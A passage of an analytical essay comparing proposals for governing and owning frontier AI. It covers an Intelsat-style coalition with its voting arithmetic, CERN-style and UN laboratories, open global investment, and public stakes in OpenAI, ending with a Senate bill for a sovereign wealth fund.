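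The members would make most decisions by simple majority and major ones by two thirds. The major decisions include:

- which company to hire
- the limits on the model specification, for example that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and whether a non-member is in good standing
- enforcement of the rules and changes to the treaty

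### Counting the votes

MacAskill gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. The main text requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes.

Suppose the draft treaty applies and governments vote every share. The United States has 52 of the 100 votes and needs another 14.7 to pass a measure. The other eight founders have 15, so all nine together have 67, a third of a vote more than they need, and the remaining members can't block them with 33. If even one average-sized founder dissents, the United States has to find votes outside the founding group. The other members, including the founders, can't pass anything without the United States because together they have only 48 votes.

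The United States could also ignore all the other founders. If China bought all of the 23% on sale, the two countries would together have 75 votes. They could then loosen the limits on the model specification over the objections of Britain, Japan and everyone else.

Companies' shares make the count harder. Companies can't vote, but MacAskill doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If companies held *c* points and these dropped out, the total would fall to 100 − *c*, and the United States would have two thirds on its own once

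52 ≥ ⅔ × (100 − *c*), or *c* ≥ 22.

Companies would therefore have to buy nearly everything on sale. If they bought all 23 points, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%.

The 10% for countries in good standing could make this result much easier to reach. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members' shares may carry no votes either. If that entire 10% also carried no votes, the United States would need companies to hold only 12 of the 23 points.

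| What counts towards the total | Total votes | Votes needed for two thirds | What the United States needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares; governments vote all of them | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 of the other 48 |
| All shares; companies hold 23 and can't vote them | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 of the other 25 |
| Only voting shares; governments buy all 23, but the reserved 10 carry no votes | 90 | 60 | 8 of the other 38 |
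| Only voting shares; companies hold 23 | 77 | 51.3 | Nothing |
| Only voting shares; companies hold 23, and the reserved 10 carry no votes | 67 | 44.7 | Nothing |

The ambiguity could also work against the United States. If companies' shares stayed in the total but nobody voted them, they would have the same effect as votes against every proposal. If companies held all 23 points, the other founders could block a major decision by voting together, because the United States and the reserved 10% would total only 62%.

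A similar problem would arise on the first day, when nobody would yet own the 23% that the project would sell in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 votes. Under the draft treaty, it could then choose the company and set the first limits on the model specification by itself, before any later member had bought a share.

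Requiring six founders to agree solves most of this. The United States would need the support of at least five others, however the shares were counted, and any four founders could block a major decision. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, which together have about 90 million people, could do so. If the final treaty followed the appendix and omitted this requirement, it would remove the proposal's most dependable limit on American power.

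Neither version limits the United States on ordinary matters, some of which are important. Decisions on Intelsat's main budgets and user charges needed 12.5 points from other members, but MacAskill's list of major decisions includes neither budgets nor charges. It also omits permission for large training runs outside the project, so the United States could apparently allow an American company to train a frontier model and refuse a Japanese one, unless the members treated permission as a form of enforcement.

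### How many people would have a stake

The nine founding countries have roughly 760 million people, or about 9% of humanity. This is more than twice the American share of 4.2%, but the group leaves out everyone in Africa, Latin America and South Asia. Forethought's note calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". MacAskill accepts this because he thinks a wider group may not be feasible and the realistic alternative may be one country making all the decisions.

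The stakes would also be unequal within the group. The other eight founders have about 5% of the world's people and would get 15% of the equity, so the average American's stake would be about four times as large as the average German's or Canadian's.

The Gini coefficient allows a rough comparison with a national project. If Americans owned a project in equal parts and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 0.96. For MacAskill's project, it would be about 0.60 if governments outside the founding group bought all of the 23% and shares were equal per head within each of three groups: Americans, citizens of the other founders, and everyone else. It would be about 0.85 if a very small number of private investors bought the 23% instead. The last two figures are based on the assumptions that every country stays in good standing and that citizens share equally in what their governments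 own, so the real distribution would be less equal. They also exclude the price of the shares. Ownership would still be noticeably wider than in an American project, though much of the improvement would depend on who bought the 23%.

### Why the United States might agree

The United States set up Intelsat with other countries although it could have built the satellites alone. It faced no substantial foreign pressure to share the project, and it committed to a partnership before it had a serious plan for how the partnership would work. It needed other countries mainly to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

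It depends on other countries more heavily for AGI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories can't currently do without. MacAskill lists several things that the United States would gain from a joint project:

- other countries would share the cost
- foreign researchers, and Americans who were reluctant to work on a purely national project, would be more willing to join and to accept strict security
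- the project would be first in line for chips, and suppliers might agree not to sell the most advanced ones to anyone else
- additional checks would make it harder for any one person or body to take too much power

Cost-sharing may be a weaker reason for the United States to join a coalition than it looks. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the 90% of shares that are paid for covered this, the American part would be about $580 billion. But he also wants the project to fund much larger runs. For a run three times as large, at three times the cost, the American part would be about $1.7 trillion, more than the whole cost of the original run. The United States might want the longer lead over its competitors that this would bring, but sharing the cost wouldn't save it money.

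Other countries could also put pressure on the United States. They could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or close their markets to American AI. They could start a rival programme, as European countries did in aircraft with Airbus. Some might even threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form first and negotiate together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

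These threats sound far-fetched now. They would be more plausible if governments believed an intelligence explosion was close, because a country that expected to lose all its power would take risks it wouldn't take in a trade dispute. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable in scale to electricity or the internet. In that case, the threats would be less convincing and cost-sharing would be a relatively more important part of the argument.

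He also argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little. This is a fair point about feasibility, but the bargain's main weakness is that its terms are easier for the United States to accept because they leave it in charge of most decisions. If its partners asked for a 40% cap from the start, they would need much stronger threats.

The other founders have a simpler choice. If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone or leave it to American companies, a small vote and a share of the profits are better than neither. A country with an important part of the chip supply chain might still hold out for more. MacAskill and Hadshar think that more equal bargaining power could make the negotiations slower than Intelsat's, which took two years from the act of Congress to the signing.

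### Objections to a joint project

The bureaucracy that MacAskill worries about could make the project fall behind competitors, or handle safety incompetently and lose control of the AI. Involving more countries could also make secrets harder to protect. Intelsat's record slightly eases the worry about bureaucracy, since COMSAT managed the engineering and the network covered the world within five years of the interim agreements. But Intelsat's members were choosing satellites and setting charges, while members of an AI project might have to decide within days whether to pause a training run.

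Military use is a harder problem. Armed forces cared about communications satellites too, but they could build their own classified systems and leave the civilian network to Intelsat. A single AGI model, however, could do legal work, plan a cyberattack and design weapons. The United States might therefore refuse to share the technology. Even if it were willing, its export controls could make sharing difficult, as they did when Intelsat sought technical information from military systems.

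Forethought's Intelsat report suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes countries, which already trust one another with secrets, or giving only a few founders full access to the technology. Four of the nine founders in MacAskill's later proposal are outside Five Eyes. He presumably includes them because the United States needs their part of the chip supply chain, but the project's best source of bargaining power then also adds to its security problem. MacAskill and Hadshar also hope that AI could monitor whether anyone used the models for military purposes, though they are far from certain it will be able to.

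Merging the members' frontier projects would also concentrate power, much as a single national project would. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that companies would make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. A monopoly that can pause development would then be less necessary.

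The renegotiation might also come too late. Under the draft treaty, permanent terms would replace the interim ones no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years, long enough for the United States to get the system it wanted. If AI began to improve itself rapidly soon after AGI, the most important decisions could easily all be made within those five years, and the United States would have a majority on ordinary matters throughout.

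## Worldwide and regional public laboratories

Some proposals would admit every country, on more equal terms than MacAskill's coalition would. Others would leave out the United States, so that its allies would have a frontier model that the US government couldn't switch off. Both kinds often use the name of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

### How CERN pays and votes

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) came into force in September 1954, fifteen months after it opened for signature. Each member state pays according to its national income and has one vote in the council. Most decisions require a simple majority of the members voting, and the budget requires two thirds of them. Starting a new programme or appointing a director-general requires two thirds of all members, and admitting another country requires the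 agreement of every member.

Unlike Intelsat, which tied votes to money, CERN gives members almost no extra voting power for paying more. Its 25 members' contributions for 2026 total 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany contributes 20.4% and Estonia 0.17%, so Germany pays about 120 times as much for the same vote. The 13 members that pay least contribute 12.5% of the money, and together they could win an ordinary vote. The 17 that pay least contribute 22.7% and could pass a budget over the objections of Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Poland.

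The largest contributors can probably accept this because they lose little when outvoted. A member pays only for the programmes it has joined, and there are no large profits to divide. Members get facilities and training for their scientists and a say in which machines to build. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so non-members get the findings too. CERN also made the World Wide Web free for anyone to use. Nine associate members, including India and Brazil, pay a total of 43 million francs, but the convention gives votes only to full members.

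An AI laboratory would struggle to keep these terms. Its best model could have military uses regardless of its charter, publishing the weights would make those uses available to everyone, and the profits might be enormous. The United States would have much more to lose from Estonia's vote than Germany does now.

### What "CERN for AI" can mean

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the use of the name "CERN for AI" for very different institutions. In a reply to a reader, the author cites a Simon Institute catalogue of 14 proposals and three existing projects, and says the reply was written with Claude. Some people want a shared research facility, while others want one body with a monopoly on frontier training, or a new frontier laboratory outside the United States and China.

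A shared facility would be the closest to CERN itself. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a partnership for developing advanced AI and called it "akin to" CERN. The Commission's science advisers had already recommended a "distributed institute for AI", according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). European governments would presumably control the budget through the EU's usual procedures, and researchers across the continent could use the computers. Such an institute could help many scientists without coming near the frontier of AI. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Pataki and Reddel call for something larger because they expect the leading countries to extend their lead and catching up to cost more each year.

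*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving a single secure facility a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Signatory states would require their cloud companies to block training runs elsewhere above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty.

The consortium would be at the frontier because nobody else could legally build more capable AI, though the frontier might move slowly. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would stop if they couldn't. Any state could join, and members would share the benefits equitably, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. States that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips.

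A small state's say in the consortium would depend on the voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, promises democratic oversight and would have world leaders and AI experts decide when further development is safe. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, also favours a joint development effort in the global interest, though he writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that he isn't sure it is the right overall plan.

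### A frontier laboratory without the United States

The most detailed European plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Membership would start with the EU and its close economic partners, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of government representatives would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions, but would not run daily operations. Votes would depend partly on investment, whereas each CERN member state has one vote. Changes such as admitting new members could require separate supermajorities of the full members and the founders. Partial members would pay less and have access only to the less sensitive work.

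Who could use the results would depend on how dangerous they were:

- The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models.
- Once publication became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies in exchange for funding.
- If even licensing became too risky, it would keep the weights and sell access to the model over the internet. Members might then share the revenue.

Under this plan, outsiders would get less access as the laboratory's models improved. A Kenyan start-up could use an early model however it liked, but it might have to rent the best one on terms set by governments that Kenyans can't vote for.

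In *The Moonshot* (2026), AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes a more ambitious project. He published the essay in June, just after the American government interrupted access to Claude Fable 5. He argues that America's allies need a frontier system of their own, at almost any price, if the best systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage and the allies can't rely on America for them. He isn't sure of either premise and still thinks deals with the United States are the best option.

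Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the likely members. He would welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would reliably join, given their ties to the United States and need for security guarantees. Washington could also persuade members to leave one at a time, for example by offering a country new data centres and an exemption from export controls. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the start.

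The three likely members have roughly 520 million people, about 6% of humanity. Even if all those people had an equal say, the project would answer to only about one and a half times as many people as an American national project. It would matter more as a second frontier project alongside the American one, because the two together would answer to about a tenth of the world.

Whether such a coalition could reach the frontier is disputed. Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues think it could. Their November 2025 report, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projects that pooled computing will be enough for frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left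 those countries for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return.

### What governments have paid for

By late 2026 European governments had funded computers and research programmes, but no public laboratory on the scale of these plans existed. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer is already running with 24,000 graphics processors. The EU also plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 specialised chips each.

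| Effort | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, all members' contributions | Paid yearly | 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026 |
| South Korea's frontier AI project | Planned, to start in 2027 | About $3.5 billion |
| EU spending on AI computing | Committed | Over €20 billion |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Proposed | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Leicht's moonshot | Proposed | About $500 billion over four years |
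| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, capital spending | Expected | Over $700 billion in 2026 |

The last figure comes from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, which says that no coalition of middle powers could hope to match it dollar for dollar. The figure overstates what a rival project would have to match, because it includes some spending on things other than AI and covers several competing projects. In a year, the Brussels plan would spend about 2% of what these five companies spend, and Leicht's a little under a fifth.

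Petropoulos and colleagues would put €25 billion into data centres, not much more than the EU's €20 billion. The main difference is how Europe would use the chips. Petropoulos and colleagues think the EU's existing AI Factories programme is useful for start-ups and academics, but is too small and spread out for frontier work and lacks its own research strategy. Martinet and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

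Two newer European schemes come closer to building models. The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if it is well designed, according to Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar submission*. The Frontier AI Initiative would bring governments, investors and philanthropies together to develop European AI companies. Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* supports the scheme's plan to hand these companies over once "private capital can take over". This would end public control at about the time the companies became important enough for control to matter.

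Canada and Germany signed a technology alliance in February 2026, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. The deal would give the two middle powers a larger shared AI company, but it would be privately owned.

Leicht expects the price of his project to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. At that rate, it had reached roughly $600 billion by December. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best on the subject but worries that setting such a high bar amounts to arguing for doing nothing. The worry is fair if a cheaper laboratory would still be useful, which depends on what people want from it.

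### A project under the United Nations

A UN-led project would give every state some representation. In his comparison for Forethought, MacAskill concedes that it would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China, which would lower the risk of a race or a war. Bostrom also concedes that China might be more willing to close its own projects in favour of an intergovernmental body than in favour of an American company, even if China could buy shares in the company on equal terms.

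A project that represents every state would not necessarily represent every person equally. If each country had one vote, the least populous two thirds of UN members could outvote the rest with less than a tenth of the world's people. Many of the governments voting would not have won a free election. The UN's own plans are also much more modest than a worldwide project. Bostrom points out that its 2024 report on AI asked for a scientific panel, training programmes and better coordination, and he cites the report as a sign of how far away such a project is.

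He and MacAskill both doubt that such a project is feasible. Governments and investors that now have power over AI would have to give some of it up, and somebody would have to fund the project. MacAskill's $1 trillion training run would cost more than 600 times the 2026 contributions to CERN.

Bostrom also expects international bodies to be too slow to compete. CERN partly answers this objection, because its convention entered into force fifteen months after signature, though its members had no reason to hurry and had been planning together since early 1952. A better reply is that slowness only matters if somebody else is faster, and under a worldwide cap on training a cautious laboratory would not fall behind. Bostrom responds that great powers willing to accept such a cap might also be willing to leave AGI to one company in which they could all invest. He concedes that they might not be,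 and it seems easier for a Chinese leader to defend a treaty organisation at home than a minority holding in an American company.

Security is harder because the project might employ people from nearly 200 countries, some with diplomatic protection, and any of them could steal the weights or pass on research secrets. CERN doesn't face this problem because it publishes its results. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join but admit very few people to the most advanced research, with background checks, separate teams and computers cut off from the internet. They suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. Restricting access this way would protect the weights better, but it would weaken the votes of countries with nobody inside. Bangladesh, for example, might have to vote on whether to deploy a model without any independent way to find out what the model could do.

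MacAskill's worry about stalemate comes from the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A worldwide laboratory wouldn't have to answer to the Council. At CERN, a single member can veto the admission of a new country but not the budget. The United States and China would still have to sign the laboratory's charter, and each might demand a veto as a condition of signing. Disagreement over vetoes helped defeat the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

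The harm from a deadlocked board would depend on the default rule. If every large training run needed the board's approval, a deadlock would amount to a pause. If runs went ahead unless the board stopped them, one veto could keep a dangerous run going.

Authoritarian governments might also demand concessions before joining a worldwide project. MacAskill's draft treaty promises countries in good standing that AI will not be used to persecute people on their own soil, and a government that already persecutes its citizens might refuse to sign unless that promise is removed or weakened. MacAskill expects democracies to be more open to moral reflection and compromise. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a coalition of democracies is unlikely to have a majority of leaders who do. A worldwide project would lose this safeguard.

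However, leaving authoritarian countries out does little for their citizens. Excluding China leaves more than a billion people with no say in the project, even indirectly, and gives their government a reason to build its own. Compared with a project that excludes such countries, a UN project might therefore protect people better from other countries' AI but worse from their own government's. Which matters more depends on how likely a race or war would be if China were left out, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

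### Access from behind the frontier

A public laboratory can be useful without leading the field. Cloud providers and public computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled capacity to offer Apertus, an open-source language model built in Switzerland, free to people around the world (Taipei Times, 2025). Its users gained access to AI but no say over what Anthropic or OpenAI builds next.

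If a much better-funded laboratory stayed four months behind the leaders and released everything it made, people anywhere could run a model almost as good as the best one for little more than the cost of the computing. The leading companies would have to cut their prices on anything more than four months old. A country that lost access to American models could also use the laboratory's models instead.

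If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, most users would lose very little from a four-month delay, and having a project four months behind might be nearly as good as having the leading one. In an intelligence explosion, all the decisions that matter could be made within those four months. Members of the project that is behind would have no vote on those decisions, and their older model might protect them poorly against an attack that used the newer one.

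The follower could still change the leader's incentives, though not always in a helpful way and without giving outsiders any right to direct the leader. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht explains why the United States would object to an open project four months behind. Terrorists and hostile states would get each dangerous capability four months after the Americans did, and the leading companies would have only that long to sell an exclusive product. A leader under this pressure would also lose more by pausing for safety work.

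Middle powers can also get access to AI models without building a laboratory. Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks many of them would do better to align with the United States or China. It suggests they offer AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to their models. Such a deal would cost far less than Leicht's moonshot, but it would depend on the supplier and its government being willing to honour the guarantee.

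## Private companies with widely held shares or public stakes

A country that can't build a frontier laboratory could also buy part of a company that already has one. Shares give their owner some of the profits and usually some votes, unlike a contract for access. Under Bostrom's open global investment model, governments, pension funds and individuals everywhere could buy shares. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't have very high conviction in it. He wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives, and thinks it gives them a reason to resist changes, such as nationalisation, that would exclude most of the world from ownership.

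### How open global investment would work

In Bostrom's main example, one American company sells its shares on the stock market, though he is neutral about whether there should be one company or several. He would encourage foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, to invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.

Under one proposal, the company could issue several classes of share that all pay out profits but carry different numbers of votes. For example, a class A share might have one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Everyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares reserved for founders. The United States could also offer class C shares to countries that agree to restrict chip exports to its rivals.

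These numbers allow a very large gap between money and votes. Suppose a company has only class A and class C shares, and class C makes up a fraction *c* of the total. Its holders have a majority of the votes once

1,000 × *c* > 1 − *c*, or *c* > 1/1,001.

Founders entitled to about 0.1% of the profits could outvote everyone else. A foreign government that bought its full 20% in class A shares would have about 10% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, but a company could follow his model for profits but not for votes, as Anthropic roughly did when it went public.

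As regulator, the host government could block a product, vet staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, so both the company and the state could stop a dangerous model. Bostrom expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so he suggests that the company could meet regularly with a government task force or have officials work inside it. But foreign shareholders would then need more reassurance that those officials wouldn't take over the company.

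### Protecting foreign shareholders

In the full version of the model, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also hold some of its intellectual property through overseas subsidiaries and put data centres in several countries. The governments of those countries might jointly hold the keys to shut the data centres down.

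Bostrom thinks American property law protects foreigners better than a treaty would. The Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue. But Congress can override a treaty with a later statute and leave the other parties without a remedy in American courts. He acknowledges that property protections have had exceptions, since the Supreme Court narrowly let the government out of promises to repay debts in gold in 1935, and sanctions laws have allowed presidents to freeze foreigners' assets.

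The government could also weaken foreign shareholders without taking their shares. It already reviews foreign investment in defence companies, and can cap foreigners' holdings or restrict their votes and access to information. If it treated an AGI company the way it treats Lockheed Martin, foreign investors might lose their influence over the company just when it became important enough for them to want that influence.

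One reader objected that Chinese law protects investors much less. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version of the model less likely but wouldn't make it less attractive if it happened.

He also expects politically influential shareholders to resist confiscation out of self-interest, which might protect small foreign investors as well. The same self-interest might turn influential people against expensive safety rules. Another reader, discussing early investment in Anthropic, pointed out that anyone who owns part of a leading lab loses money by lobbying for regulation that lowers its value.

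### How evenly each arrangement spreads ownership

Bostrom claims that private ownership may represent more of the world than one nation's government does. He puts the Gini coefficient at about 0.89 for global wealth and 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, both below the 0.96 for an American project in which every citizen has an equal share. He estimates the figure for share ownership from the one for wealth, adjusting upward because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1% of Americans own about 35% of the country's wealth but 54% of its publicly traded shares.

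Equal shares for the citizens of the nine founding countries in Forethought's coalition, who make up about 9% of humanity, would give 0.91 on the same measure.

| Arrangement | Who is assumed to own what | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| American national project | Equal shares for all Americans | 0.96 |
| Project of the EU, Canada and Australia | Equal shares for all their citizens | 0.94 |
| Coalition of MacAskill's nine founders | Equal shares for all their citizens | 0.91 |
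| Open global investment | AI shares spread like other shares today | 0.90–0.92 |
| MacAskill's full proposal | Unequal shares for founders, with a third of the equity for others | 0.60–0.85 |
| Worldwide project | Equal shares for everyone | 0 |

On this measure, open global investment scores only 0.04 to 0.06 higher than an American national project. It scores about the same as a project owned only by the nine founders, and lower than MacAskill's full proposal, which reserves some equity for countries that can't afford to buy in. A worldwide project with equal shares would score far higher than any of these, but it might not be possible to set one up.

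Bostrom's estimate for open global investment may also be too low. It assumes that ownership of AI companies would be spread in the same way as ownership of other listed companies. Founders, employees and early investors usually hold a large part of a young company, so ownership of the leading AI developers is probably more concentrated than ownership of listed companies in general.

### What the coefficient leaves out

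Bostrom compares two ideal cases. The 0.96 figure depends on American democracy giving every citizen an equal stake, an assumption he calls optimistic. The 0.90 to 0.92 range depends on the company selling shares to anyone who can pay, and on the host government allowing those sales.

The figures also give little information about the poor. If a distribution has a coefficient of *G*, the poorer half of the population can own at most (1 − *G*)/2 of the total. At 0.91, that is 4.5%, which they would own only if one person owned 91% and everyone else split the rest equally. In practice, most of the poorer half own no shares at all. A farmworker in Mozambique with no savings would get nothing through share ownership under open global investment, and nothing from an American project either.

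With Bostrom's 1,000-vote shares, profits could have a coefficient of 0.91 while a few people controlled every decision. Even when each share has one vote, most investors don't cast their votes themselves. Bostrom cites 2017 research that found three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, controlled about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

He compares these managers to elected politicians, since in both cases many people choose a few who decide for them. The comparison is only partly convincing. Savers can switch funds, but they mostly choose a fund for its fees and returns, and a saver with a million dollars counts a thousand times as much as one with a thousand. Some funds let investors direct their own votes, which would deal with the first problem, but wealthier investors would still have more influence.

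Bostrom has two replies to the concern that people without shares would miss out. One is that governments would tax AI profits and spend the money on their citizens, which he thinks substantially widens his model's advantage. How much this helps depends on which government collects the tax, and he says elsewhere in the paper that most of the revenue would go to the country where the company is incorporated.

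As a simplified example, suppose 9% of humanity own the company in equal parts, including half of all Americans. If the United States took 21% of the profits (the ordinary federal rate) and shared the money equally among Americans, the coefficient would fall only from 0.91 to about 0.906. Sharing the same money equally among everyone in the world would lower it to 0.72. Tax would therefore make this ownership model much more inclusive only if the host country sent money abroad or other countries could tax their own shareholders heavily.

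His other reply is that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own, but they would need a lot of money. OpenAI raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That valuation is about $150 for every person alive. Nigeria has nearly 3% of the world's people, so a proportional stake in OpenAI would cost it about $36 billion, and OpenAI might lose to a competitor.

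The United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million people, can more easily afford a stake. Its funds discussed investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*, and a group of Emirati investors joined the funding round. So foreign governments can already buy stakes in American AI companies, as Bostrom hoped, but those that do tend to be rich.

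### Wei Dai's objection

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in a comment on Bostrom's paper. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he didn't want to add to the risk that AI destroys humanity. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a $170 billion valuation. Dai thinks the founders and early investors of AGI companies have made the world more dangerous, and that open global investment would legitimise giving them enormous wealth or influence in return.

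Bostrom answered that market economies rarely tie people's rewards to their effect on extinction risk. He thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules, and that moral praise or blame is a better response to what they did. Governments could still tax the winners more. He suggested, for example, an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Someone who gained $2 trillion would pay an extra $100 billion.

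This reasonably answers the question about past investors, but Dai was also worried about incentives. If governments promise in advance to protect the profits from AGI, the next founder has more reason to take the same risks. A tax on very large gains wouldn't help much, because it would apply equally to careful and careless companies.

Another reader suggested legal liability, citing a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. AI companies would have to pay for near misses, and carry insurance if the possible damages were more than they could afford. A careless company would then have higher costs before it made large profits. Liability is a form of regulation, so it would fit within Bostrom's model, but insurers would have very little evidence for setting premiums.

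### OpenAI's offer of a public stake

A government that wants its citizens to share in AI profits could also take a minority stake in an AI company and leave it private. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. According to corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would hold long-term assets in AI firms and other businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Altman called the paper a starting point.

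President Trump confirmed in June that his administration was discussing stakes in AI companies. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) lists other routes under discussion, including government representatives on company boards, targeted taxes, and federal funding in exchange for shares. OpenAI had proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to the US government, according to reports in July (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

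The offer may be partly an attempt by Altman to make friends in government, a possibility Sebastian Mallaby raises in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. When *Time* later asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No deal seems to have followed.

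If the government had to buy its stake, it would need far more money than it has spent on such deals so far. It paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel in 2025. The same percentage of OpenAI would now cost about $124 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the administration's spending on all its corporate stakes at about $30 billion, roughly a quarter of that amount.

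### What a 5% stake would pay

Suppose OpenAI donates 5% of its shares to a fund at the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the donation doesn't change the company's value. Suppose also that the fund has no running costs, pays out 5% of its value each year, and divides the money equally among 343 million Americans.

| | Total | Per American | Per person, if shared worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
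| Value of the stake | $62.5 billion | $182 | $7.60 |
| Annual payment | $3.1 billion | $9 | 38 cents |

Alaska's oil fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. To pay every American that much, the AI fund would need about $6.9 trillion. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth that if the company's value rose about 110-fold. Such growth is hard to imagine for an ordinary business, but perhaps not for one that automated most of the economy. Donations from other AI companies would also help, and Altman has suggested that they contribute too.

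The government already has a claim on OpenAI's future profits through corporation tax. If it takes 21% in tax and then owns 5% of what remains, its total share rises to about 25%. Raising the tax rate by four percentage points would have much the same effect on a profitable company. The main financial advantage of a stake is that it gains value as soon as investors expect large profits, which might be years before the company pays any tax.

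A public stake can also lose value quickly. The government's Intel stake rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion in a few weeks. Losses would probably come at a bad time, because many Americans' pensions already depend on AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists several technology companies with large AI businesses that together make up more than 40% of the S&P 500 by value. A fund that held a wider range of assets, as OpenAI proposed, would be somewhat safer.

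### A bill to take half

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to have a much larger stake. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate in June, would require any company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue to give the government half its equity. The bill covers chips, data centres and advanced robots as well as AI models. Companies would have to issue new shares, so one with a million shares would create another million, and every existing shareholder's percentage would halve.

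The government would receive the same proportion of each class of share, including those with extra votes. Anthropic would presumably have to issue a copy of the special share that gives its founders 50.1% of general votes. If the two special shares split those votes equally, the founders would have about 25% of all votes and the government would have half. The government could then block most shareholder decisions, and would need very little support from other shareholders to pass one.

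Seven commissioners would cast these votes and choose representatives for the companies' boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and could dismiss them only for cause. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use its holdings to coordinate competing companies.

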